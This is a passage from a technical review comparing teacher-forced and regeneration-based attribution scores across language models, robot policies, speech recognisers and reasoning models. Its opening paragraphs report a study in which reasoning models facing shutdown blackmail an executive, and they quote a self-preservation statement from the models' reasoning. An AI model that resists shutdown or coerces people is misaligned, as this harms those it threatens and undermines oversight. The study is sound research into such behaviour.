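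They applied both measures to a scenario in which an AI model learns from company emails that it will be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. They used 20 texts ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and ran 100 rollouts for every sentence. Under the simpler measure, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important. Under the measure that required the removed content to stay absent, sentences that formed a plan stood out as more important. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", stopped reappearing after about one to four removals and had almost no effect on the outcome.

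A small calculation shows why a single regeneration can mislead. Suppose a model blackmails in 90% of runs when a certain plan appears in its reasoning and in 30% when it doesn't. After an experimenter removes the plan, the model writes it again 80% of the time. The blackmail rate is then

$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 78\%$$

Removing the plan once lowers the rate by 12 points, although the rate is 60 points lower when the plan is absent. The plan returns in four out of five regenerations, so an experimenter who regenerates only once may conclude that removing it has no effect.

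The 12-point change is the relevant one for an operator who deletes a sentence from a prompt, because the operator should expect the model to fill in what is missing whenever it can. The 60-point change matters more to someone who wants to know whether an idea drives a decision.

The larger figure may overstate the plan's effect, however, because runs in which the plan never reappears aren't a random sample. The model may have taken a milder direction in those runs for some other reason, which made it less likely both to restate the plan and to blackmail anyone. Selecting those runs would then attribute part of that other reason's effect to the plan.

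Writing a replacement sentence by hand isn't a reliable alternative. Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten doubts and ethical questions into the reasoning, which changed the blackmail rate very little. When the model itself generated sentences with a similar meaning at the same point, the effects were much larger, and for some texts these sentences eliminated blackmail entirely. The handwritten sentences often fit the context badly, and the model's reasoning continued as if they weren't there or quickly returned to its earlier course.

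### Effects that pass through an environment

A software agent or robot receives an observation after each action, such as a tool's result or a camera image. Write $a_t$ for the action at step $t$, $o_{t+1}$ for the observation that follows, $h_t$ for everything up to that action, and $\pi$ for the policy's action probabilities. The probability of a complete run is

$$p(\text{run} \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid x, h_t)\; P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

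If a deletion changes only what the policy receives, the environment's factors $P$ are the same with $x$ and $x'$, so they cancel from the log-probability drop. The drop is therefore easy to compute without running the environment, but it contains no information about how the environment would respond to an action missing from the record. Importance sampling from other recorded runs can help only if those runs contain the action.

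*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses a compromise for software agents. Its method keeps the log fixed up to one decision, edits the context there, and samples the next action many times with and without the edit. The paper avoids rerunning the whole task because this takes many resources and because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. The comparison can show that an edit changes the agent's choice, but finding out whether the new choice leads to success requires continuing the run, as Shah's replay system does.

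Robot researchers often test a policy in open loop. They feed it recorded images and arm positions and measure how far its proposed movement is from the recorded one, or how much the proposed movement changes when an input changes. This is analogous to teacher forcing, because the recording determines each new state regardless of what the policy proposes. But the distances aren't likelihood scores and don't sum to a log-probability, so the earlier results about KL divergence don't apply to them.

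Early studies of game-playing agents showed how much immediate and eventual effects can differ. Researchers had explained these agents with saliency maps, some of which they made by blurring part of a frame and measuring how the agent's preferences among actions changed. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 46 claims based on saliency maps and found that only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

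They tested one such claim on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. They changed the displayed score in four ways while the agent played, for example by resetting it to zero every few steps. The agent's total reward fell by varying amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed almost the same. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.274. Blurring a score and displaying a false one are different interventions, so some disagreement was likely, but the saliency maps didn't predict how well the agent would play.

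### Replacing a robot's inputs one phase at a time

The direct way to include the environment is to rerun the task with the altered input. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did this by painting objects out of a robot's camera images. Covering the target object with background lowered the success rate of the policy π0.5 by 76 points on average. This figure doesn't show when during the task the robot needed to see the object.

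Kim and Park designed IMPACT-VLA to answer that question. They studied OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, on 30 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, in which a robot arm moves household objects. The policy has four inputs: a fixed camera, a camera on the wrist, the state of the arm, and a written instruction. It plans eight movements at a time. Their procedure was:

1. Record one successful run of the task, and divide it into three to six phases at points where the movements change character.
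2. Treat each input in each phase as a separate block. A task with five phases has 20 blocks.
3. Replace selected blocks with uninformative values, namely an average image, an average arm state or an empty instruction.
4. Run the task again from the same starting position. The policy gets new observations at every step, so they reflect whatever the robot has done differently.
5. Record whether the task succeeded, and compute a Shapley value for each block from many combinations of replaced blocks.

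This takes a lot of computation. With 20 blocks and the 128 random orderings used, one task needs 2,688 runs for each kind of replacement. Trying every combination of blocks would take over a million runs.

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once between phases, which a single score per input would not show. In one group of tasks, for example, the wrist camera mattered most near the beginning and the arm state mattered more later.

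Kim and Park compared their ranking of blocks with several others, including Static Action Perturbation, a baseline that uses only the immediate change in action when a block is replaced. For the deletion test, they replaced the one to five highest-ranked blocks, ran the task again and measured how much success fell. For the insertion test, they kept only those blocks and measured how much success returned. Higher is better in both columns, unlike in the deletion curves for image classifiers.

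| How the blocks were ranked | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within one phase at a time | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Leave-one-out, with the task run again | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

IMPACT-VLA beat the immediate-change ranking on both tests, and the confidence intervals for the differences exclude zero. IMPACT-VLA's lead over Shapley values within one phase was not statistically clear. Ranking inputs by the immediate change in action still did far better than chance, so it identified many of the inputs that mattered. The comparison favours methods that run the task again, because they estimate their rankings from the same kind of success rate that the tests measure. The low insertion scores show that a few blocks are rarely enough to complete a task.

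Running the task again also showed that later inputs can make up for the loss of earlier ones. Kim and Park selected 1,046 pairs of blocks in which the later block seemed to matter more when the earlier one was missing. Restoring the later block raised the success rate by 2.5 points when the earlier block was intact and by 8.2 points when it was missing. Some difference was inevitable because the pairs were selected for this pattern, but a retest of the strongest pairs with new combinations showed a smaller effect in the same direction.

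They then asked whether the robot recovers by returning to its original path. In behavioural recovery, the later input brings the arm closer to that path. In functional recovery, it restores some of the lost success. Among pairs of inputs that could substitute for each other, 81.3% showed functional recovery but only 22.9% showed behavioural recovery. In 62.5% of cases, the later input helped the robot succeed without bringing it back to the original path.

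Among control pairs, which had almost no interaction, half showed behavioural recovery but only 18.8% showed functional recovery. Distance from the original path is therefore a poor indicator of task success or failure. Part of the 62.5% may come from delays, which Kim and Park's distance measure counts as deviations.

The evidence comes from one policy in simulation, with one reference run per task. The replacement images are artificial, but grey, blurred and noisy ones gave fairly similar rankings, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.82.

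### Accurate on recordings but unable to do the task

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let It Be Simple*, report a case in which an open-loop test missed a failure almost completely. They trained one small policy with all its usual inputs and another without the arm's state. On recorded demonstrations the two were equally accurate, with the second policy's error between 0.93 and 1.03 times that of the first. When they controlled the robot themselves, their success rates were very different:

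| LIBERO task group | All inputs | No arm state |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96.4% | 33.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 18.2% |
| Goal | 96.8% | 44.0% |
| Long | 85.2% | 2.0% |

Even with an error ratio near 1, the two policies could propose different movements, equally far from the demonstrator's but in different directions. One kind of error might be much easier to correct than the other. The experiment also differs from an ordinary input deletion because the second policy had learned to work without the missing input.

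To see where the failures came from, Chen and colleagues saved the simulator's exact state before and during the grasp, then let each policy continue from those states. Each percentage below comes from 36 attempts.

| Starting state | All inputs | No arm state |
|---|---|---|
| Successful run, before the grasp | 100% | 38.9% |
| Successful run, at the grasp | 100% | 50.0% |
| Failed run without arm state, before the grasp | 94.4% | 5.6% |
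| Failed run without arm state, at the grasp | 91.7% | 5.6% |

The failed runs were nearly always recoverable, because the policy with all inputs could complete them. The policy without arm state did better from good starting states than from the states it had reached itself, so its earlier movements had contributed to the failures. But it still failed at least half the time from good states, so accumulated errors don't fully explain the failures.

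One reason open-loop tests can be so lenient is that a recorded arm position already reflects the choices of a competent demonstrator. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, worked out the consequences for policies that learn from noisy readings of an object's position. Demonstrators move towards the object, so the arm's position also indicates where the object is. The policy combines the two sources and gives the reading a weight of

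$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V + s^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the noise in the reading and $V$ is the variance of the error in the estimate from the arm's position. If the typical errors are 12 mm for the reading and 7 mm for the arm, $\alpha$ is 0.25. A reading that is wrong by 10 mm then shifts the policy's estimate by only 2.5 mm, so the policy seems well protected.

This protection weakens when the policy controls the arm. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the reading is always wrong by 10 mm, and after every step the arm moves to match the policy's current estimate. The arm's position then carries the earlier error into the next estimate, and after $n$ steps the total shift is

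$$10\,\big[1 - (1-\alpha)^n\big] \text{ mm}$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, the arm's deviation is 2.5 mm after one step, 7.6 mm after five and 9.4 mm after ten. An open-loop test would measure 2.5 mm at every step, because each step starts from the demonstrator's recorded position.

In Malili's simulations, a constant error in the reading had a larger effect in closed loop than in open loop for all 15 policies that passed checks fixed in advance. The stronger prediction, that the policy would follow the wrong reading completely, held for eight of them.

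Other robot experiments showed similar gaps. *When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a policy that had errors of only centimetres on held-out recordings but never completed a task. Its errors compounded through the arm's state until the policy output a position that the arm couldn't reach. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that policies on a real UR5 arm made coherent one-step predictions but didn't produce stable movements over a whole run.

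### An input that matters in neither test

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can also agree. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot system in which a planner writes a list of waypoints and an executor turns each one into movements. Each waypoint has a target position, a gripper setting and a duration. The executor also has access to the camera images and the instruction.

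One experiment erased the planned endpoint by replacing the target position with the arm's current position. The open-loop test did this on 64 segments, with all other inputs and the executor's random noise held fixed. Erasing the endpoint changed the movements only 0.6% as much as drawing new random noise did. The closed-loop test erased every endpoint while the robot worked through a set of long tasks from 500 starting states, and success stayed at 91.0%. The executor had evidently learned to work from the images and instruction and barely used the planned position.

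If erasing an input has exactly zero effect on every action along the original run, a rerun without that input and with the same random noise will match the original. The first action is unchanged, so the next state is unchanged, and so on to the end. An effect of 0.6% on a sample of segments doesn't guarantee a match because small differences can grow, so the closed-loop test was still necessary.

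Xie and colleagues then fed the endpoint more directly into the executor and added noise to the endpoint during training so that the executor couldn't rely on it alone. Erasing the endpoint now changed movements by 42.6% of the noise level and lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points, from 96.2%.

An earlier attempt without these precautions had an open-loop effect of 348%, but the robot completed only 15% of its tasks even with the plan intact. The executor had learned to follow the planned displacement and made little use of the camera images, so it couldn't correct its course. The large change in movement showed that the executor used the endpoint, but it didn't measure how well the robot completed its tasks.

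## How far the two scores agree in experiments

A teacher-forced score and a free-running score can rank the parts of an input differently for several reasons. Regeneration lets the prefix change, the two scores usually measure different properties of the output, and runs vary by chance. The four studies below mostly change more than one of these factors at once, but some of their side results help to separate the causes.

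### Ranking the same input with both scores

The most direct comparison of the two scores is in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. It introduces MExGen, a method that splits a text into sentences, splits the most important sentences into phrases or words, and scores each unit by dropping it, alone or with a few others. MExGen can measure the effect of a deletion either as the fall in the original output's mean log-probability per token or by comparing the original output with a new one that the model generates after the deletion.

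Five functions can compare the original output with the one from free regeneration: embedding similarity, entailment, BERTScore, BARTScore and SUMM. BERTScore matches the tokens of the two texts by the similarity of their embeddings. BARTScore and SUMM are nearly identical, and both work like SHAP's text-only mode, in which a second model scores how likely the original output is given the new one.

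The 2025 conference version compares the scores for two small models, DistilBART on 1,000 news articles from the XSUM dataset and Flan-T5-Large on 1,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD. For both models, the scores come from C-LIME, MExGen's version of random deletion with a linear fit. The table shows how well each free-running score agrees with the log-probability score.

| Comparison function | XSUM, rank correlation | XSUM, cosine similarity | SQuAD, rank correlation | SQuAD, cosine similarity |
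|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Entailment | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| SUMM | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| BARTScore | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.84 |

The five free-running scores agree with each other much better than with the log-probability score. Their rank correlations with each other are 0.68 to 0.95 on XSUM and 0.70 to 0.90 on SQuAD. In Rezaee and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, likelihood and embedding similarity ranked attribution methods in almost the same order.

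Chance explains little of the disagreement between the two scores. The models decoded greedily, so their outputs had no sampling noise. C-LIME chooses its deletions at random, but L-SHAP, another MExGen algorithm, uses a fixed set of deletions around each unit and had similar rank correlations with log-probability, 0.40 to 0.57 on XSUM and 0.44 to 0.47 on SQuAD.

The regeneration step, and not only the comparison function, seems to contribute to the disagreement. On XSUM, BARTScore and SUMM used DistilBART as the second model, so they and the log-probability score all measure the likelihood of the original summary under the same model. The main difference is DistilBART's input, which is the altered article for the log-probability score and the new summary of that article for BARTScore and SUMM. These two comparison functions agree least with the log-probability score. However, a model trained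 to summarise articles may behave oddly when its input is already a one-sentence summary.

Greedy decoding could account for much of the gap, because a deletion with a small effect can change the log-probability of the original output without changing the regenerated text. Unimportant units would then be nearly tied under regeneration but have a definite order under log-probability.

The SQuAD figures fit this explanation. Rank correlation counts every unit equally, whereas the largest scores dominate cosine similarity. We would therefore expect the observed rank correlations near 0.4 and cosine similarities near 0.85 if both scores are high for the same few important words but differ on the rest. A good test would be to average over many sampled outputs instead of using one greedy output.

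### Testing one score with the other

The MExGen team also tested how well rankings built from one score predict another. They removed the highest-ranked units until 20% of the tokens were gone, and tracked the fall in log-probability, BERTScore or SUMM. A ranking generally did best on the measure used to build it. Rankings from log-probability did well on all three measures, including the two that use regenerated text, so the team recommends log-probability wherever it is available. These rankings may do well because log-probability registers small effects, which can add up to a visible change once several units are missing.

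A 2024 preprint of *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* had reported this on less data. It used three models, 100 articles from each of two news datasets, and 200 SQuAD questions. The later version used six models and mostly 500 to 1,000 examples per dataset. In the preprint, the ranking built from the measure used in the test was generally best in two of the three tests, but not in the BERTScore test.

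How a method combines deletions can matter more than which score it uses. PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text, computed its scores from the original output's log-probability. C-LIME with BERTScore does not use the model's probabilities, yet it could find deletions that lowered this log-probability more than those PartitionSHAP chose.

The choice of measure can also change how good a competing explanation looks. The team asked a language model, Granite-3.3-8B, to rank the parts of each article by their importance to the summary it had written. On XSUM, the area under the curve for its ranking was 9.5 when tested by log-probability, about half of C-LIME's 18.9. When tested by BARTScore on regenerated summaries, its area was 12.4 and C-LIME's was 15.4. C-LIME used the same measure as the test each time, so it had the same kind of advantage in both. We can't tell from these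 figures whether the change comes from regeneration or from BARTScore.

Speech recognition offers a test in one direction, from teacher-forced explanations to free runs. Fucci and colleagues used one English speech recogniser and two systems that translate English speech into German and Spanish. Their method, SPES, takes a spectrogram, which is a picture of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other:

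1. For each token of the original output, keep the original prefix and blank out a random half of the spectrogram's patches. Repeat this 20,000 times.
2. Each time, measure the KL divergence between the next-token distributions for the intact and altered sound. A patch's score is the average divergence over the runs in which it was blank.
3. Combine the token maps into one map for the sentence.
4. Delete the spectrogram in steps of 5%, highest scores first, and have the model write a new output after each step.
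5. Measure the accuracy of the new outputs by word error rate for recognition or BLEU for translation, and take the area under the curve.

Steps 1 and 2 are teacher-forced, while step 4 is free-running. With a good map, deletions damage the output early, so the area under the curve is large for word error rate and small for BLEU.

| How they built the map | Recognition (higher is better) | German (lower is better) | Spanish (lower is better) |
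|---|---|---|---|
| SPES | 92.5 | 2.34 | 2.45 |
| Drop in the original token's probability instead of KL divergence | 87.4 | 4.76 | 4.99 |
| Regular grid instead of patches that follow the sound | 90.7 | 2.84 | 2.93 |
| Single points of the spectrogram instead of patches | 71.4 | 8.79 | 9.03 |

On a simplified curve where the word error rate starts at 10%, rises in a straight line to 100% and stays there, an area of 92.5 would mean that the rate reaches 100% after 17% of the spectrogram is lost. An area of 87.4 would mean that it reaches 100% after 28% is lost.

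Fucci and colleagues expected KL divergence to work better than the original token's probability for two reasons. First, as Zhao and Shan similarly argued, each token competes with a large vocabulary. Second, their systems use beam search, which keeps several candidate outputs at once and doesn't always choose the most probable next token. A deletion can therefore change the output by making a previously unlikely token more likely.

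Both versions are teacher-forced, so the five-point difference comes from what they measure at each step rather than from regeneration. Part of it may come from the logarithm in KL divergence rather than from the other tokens in the vocabulary. If blanking one patch lowers a token's probability from 0.95 to 0.05 and blanking another lowers it from 0.95 to 0.001, the drops in probability are nearly equal, at 0.90 and 0.95, but the drops in log-probability are 2.9 and 6.9 nats. Adding the log-probability drop to the comparison would show whether the other tokens matter.

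The choice of what to delete mattered even more. The version that blanked single points also used KL divergence and 20,000 repetitions, but it scored 21 points lower on recognition than SPES. Two published explanations could easily disagree because they deleted different things, even if one uses teacher forcing and the other regenerates.

### Why the speech test covers whole sentences

An earlier deletion test for speech recognition added noise to the sound that a map marked as most important for one word, then checked whether that word changed while the others stayed the same. Fucci and colleagues rejected this test because it assumes that the model predicts each word independently. In an autoregressive recogniser, noise on the second word could also change the third, and the map would then score worse even if it had correctly located the sound of the second word.

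Testing the whole sentence avoids that problem but doesn't check individual tokens. If a method swapped the maps of two words, the combined map would be the same, and so would the deletion score. Fucci and colleagues have some separate evidence for the individual maps. They compared the maps with word timings from an alignment tool, and the average score was significantly higher inside a word's time span than outside it.

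The test also covers only severe damage, since the first few steps destroy most of the transcript. It shows that teacher-forced maps can locate the sound that recognition depends on, but not whether a teacher-forced score predicts the effect of a small deletion, such as half a second of speech, or whether a map built by regeneration would have done better.

### Which version people judged more faithful

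The MExGen paper also reports a user study, which favored the free-running score. The study recruited 96 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company and kept the responses of 88. Each participant saw a news article, DistilBART's summary of it and two copies of the article with important passages highlighted, one using log-probability and the other using BERTScore, the free-running score. Participants made this comparison twice for the same article, once with C-LIME and once with L-SHAP.

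In 57% of the answers, participants said the BERTScore version better explained how the model had generated the summary, while 35% favoured log-probability and the rest saw no difference. Asked which version they preferred, participants chose BERTScore in 64% of the answers and log-probability in 31%.

The 95% confidence interval for the 57% runs from 50% to 65%. Its width suggests that the analysis treated all 176 answers as independent. But each person gave two answers about the same article, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The study also used only ten articles.

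The larger problem is that participants couldn't see what the model would do after a deletion. They could only judge whether the highlighted passages looked like a sensible basis for the summary, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Their other answers support this reading. Their ratings of C-LIME and PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly, although C-LIME had done much better in the deletion test on the same model and dataset, with an area of 13.6 against 9.4. They rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although those two had scored almost the same.

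The preprint noted that the advantage of BERTScore "was not seen in the automated evaluation". The 2025 version omits this remark and describes the user study as consistent with the automated tests. The preprint's description seems more accurate, because the automated tests favoured log-probability. The preference for BERTScore in the user study is useful for designing highlights for readers, but it is weak evidence that regeneration identifies causes better than log-probability does.

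### Masking a sentence or resampling it

Reasoning models write long texts before they answer, so the effects of a deletion can spread further. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence of such a text influences each later one. The sentences come from the model's own reasoning rather than the prompt, but the choice between fixed and regenerated text is the same.

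The experiment used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten mathematics problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time. It included one correct and one incorrect reasoning text for each problem, for a total of 20 texts averaging 144 sentences each.

The fixed-text method blocks all attention to one sentence and keeps the text of every later sentence unchanged. It measures the effect on a later sentence as the KL divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the block, on a log scale and averaged over the later sentence's tokens. The resampling method generates 100 continuations that keep the original sentence and 100 that start just before it. From the second group, it uses only the runs whose replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original. It then measures the effect on a later sentence as the difference between the two groups in how often a sentence with the same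 meaning as the later one appears.

The two scores agreed weakly. Their rank correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 texts, but the mean was only 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27). For sentences fewer than five apart, the mean was 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40).

Bogdan and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the fact that blocking attention isolates direct effects, whereas resampling measures total effects. The two scores agree more closely for nearby sentences, which fits this explanation because fewer sentences in between can carry indirect influence. But nearby sentences may also influence each other more strongly, which would make their effects easier to distinguish from noise.

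Several other differences could lower the correlation even if the prefix played no role:

- Blocking attention leaves a gap, whereas resampling puts a different sentence in its place. The gap also gives the model an unfamiliar kind of input, a limitation that Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge.
- KL divergence has no sign, but the resampling score does. In one text, a sentence that added up a total made a later recheck 22 percentage points less likely. An influence like this would rank high by KL divergence and low by resampling, unless the analysis ignored the sign.
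- Resampling counts a sentence as present if the new text contains one with an embedding similarity of at least 0.8. The score therefore depends on the threshold, and it ignores changes in wording that KL divergence picks up.
- The resampling score is noisy. The cut-off for a different meaning is the median similarity, so on average about half of the 100 replacement runs count. For a later sentence that appears about half the time, the margin of error is then around 17 percentage points. Many of the effects that Bogdan and colleagues list for one text are between 6 and 25 points.

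Noise in the resampling scores lowers their measured correlation with the other scores. As a rough rule, it multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the share of the variance that is real. If half the variance were noise, a measured correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a true one of 0.28. For the true correlation to be 1, noise would have to make up 96% of the variance. Even that isn't impossible, because a text of 144 sentences has about 10,000 pairs of sentences, and in most pairs one sentence probably has almost no influence on the other. Correlating the scores from two halves of the 100 rollouts would estimate the noise directly.

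### Forcing an early answer

A second comparison in *Thought Anchors* comes closer to isolating the effect of regeneration, because both methods measure the KL divergence between distributions of final answers and use 100 answers per condition. The forced-answer method stops the reasoning after a given sentence, adds a phrase that makes the model answer immediately, and compares these answers with those the model gives when stopped one sentence earlier. The resampling method lets the model finish its reasoning, then compares the answers from runs that contain the sentence with those from runs where a sentence with a different meaning replaced it.

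The two methods ranked different kinds of sentences highest. Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers. Under resampling, the most important sentences were plans and expressions of doubt, including those in which the model retracts an earlier step.

One problem, which asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows why. The model first assumes that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal instead. The conversion gives 419,430, from which the model works out the correct answer, 19, more than 20 sentences later.

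When the model could continue reasoning, sentence 13 sharply raised its chance of a correct answer. The forced-answer method did not detect this because the model had chosen a better approach but hadn't yet calculated anything. The later calculations changed the forced answer, but they followed almost automatically from that approach.

Both methods use the same comparison function and number of samples, so these are unlikely to explain the difference. However, forced answering compares the sentence with stopping one sentence earlier, while resampling compares it with an alternative that has a different meaning. Such alternatives are less common for calculations than for plans and doubts, so the resampling estimates for calculations rest on fewer runs. Letting the reasoning continue is still the most likely explanation for the overall pattern.

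Bogdan and colleagues found a similar pattern with a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They didn't repeat the attention-blocking experiment on it, so the correlations of 0.20 and 0.34 come from one model and ten problems.

### Likelihood and correct answers

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, published in July 2026, argues that tests based on likelihood are insufficient because they rank attribution methods differently from tests based on correct answers. It compares ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM (which searches long contexts for the passages behind an output) and TokenShapley (which works from the model's internal states).

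The likelihood test is the top-$k$ log-probability drop from the ContextCite evaluation. For the accuracy test, the researchers built a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six relevant passages. If $A$ is the share of correct answers, the loss from removing the top passages is

$$\frac{A_{\text{full context}} - A_{\text{top passages removed}}}{A_{\text{full context}} - A_{\text{no context}}}$$

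A value of 1 means that removing them does as much harm as removing the entire context. These are the results for one removed passage, with the likelihood figures from TyDiQA, a question-answering dataset:

| Method | Llama 3 8B, likelihood drop | Llama 3 8B, accuracy loss | Qwen3 32B, likelihood drop | Qwen3 32B, accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64.2 | 0.38 | 40.9 | 0.07 |
| AttriBoT | 38.9 | 0.38 | 41.1 | 0.07 |
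| TracLLM | 17.3 | 0.75 | 19.6 | 0.25 |
| TokenShapley | 11.2 | 0.06 | 6.5 | 0.05 |

TracLLM ranks third by likelihood and first by accuracy on all three models, including Qwen3 8B. The two tests used different questions and passages, so the difference in rank may not reflect a conflict between the two kinds of score. The dataset alone can change how two methods compare. On Qwen3 8B, TracLLM's likelihood drop was half of AttriBoT's on TyDiQA (50 compared with 100) but almost equal to it on HotpotQA (89 compared with 92).

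Regeneration is also an unlikely cause, because the answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single letter, so a changed prefix has little opportunity to affect it. The accuracy test differs mainly in its comparison function, which counts only whether the answer is correct.

The accuracy figures also appear imprecise. For Llama, every published value for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM is a rounded multiple of one eighth. That would happen if the full context improved accuracy by only eight questions, or by eight percentage points in figures rounded to whole points. A single question or point would then change the result by 0.125. Removing TracLLM's top passage from Llama's context produced a loss of 0.75, but removing its top two produced a loss of only 0.38. The second passage might have been misleading the model, but chance is at least as likely an explanation.

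The study's preferred summary score combines accuracy with a measure of how similar a method's rankings are before and after the model has trained on some of the relevant material. On Qwen3 8B with three passages, TokenShapley scores 0.47 and TracLLM 0.45, although TracLLM does better on accuracy alone. A clean comparison would remove the same passages for the same questions and record both the log-probability drop and the change in accuracy.

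The experiments on trained knowledge are more convincing. After the models were fine-tuned on some of the material, scores from the three likelihood-based methods shifted lower, and all four methods ranked the passages differently. None of the methods could reliably identify which passages the model had trained on; the best was correct 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Regeneration wouldn't solve this problem. If the model in the bridge example had learned the engineer's name in training, both scores for deleting the report would be low. Both would correctly measure the effect of the deletion, even though the report contains the evidence for the answer.
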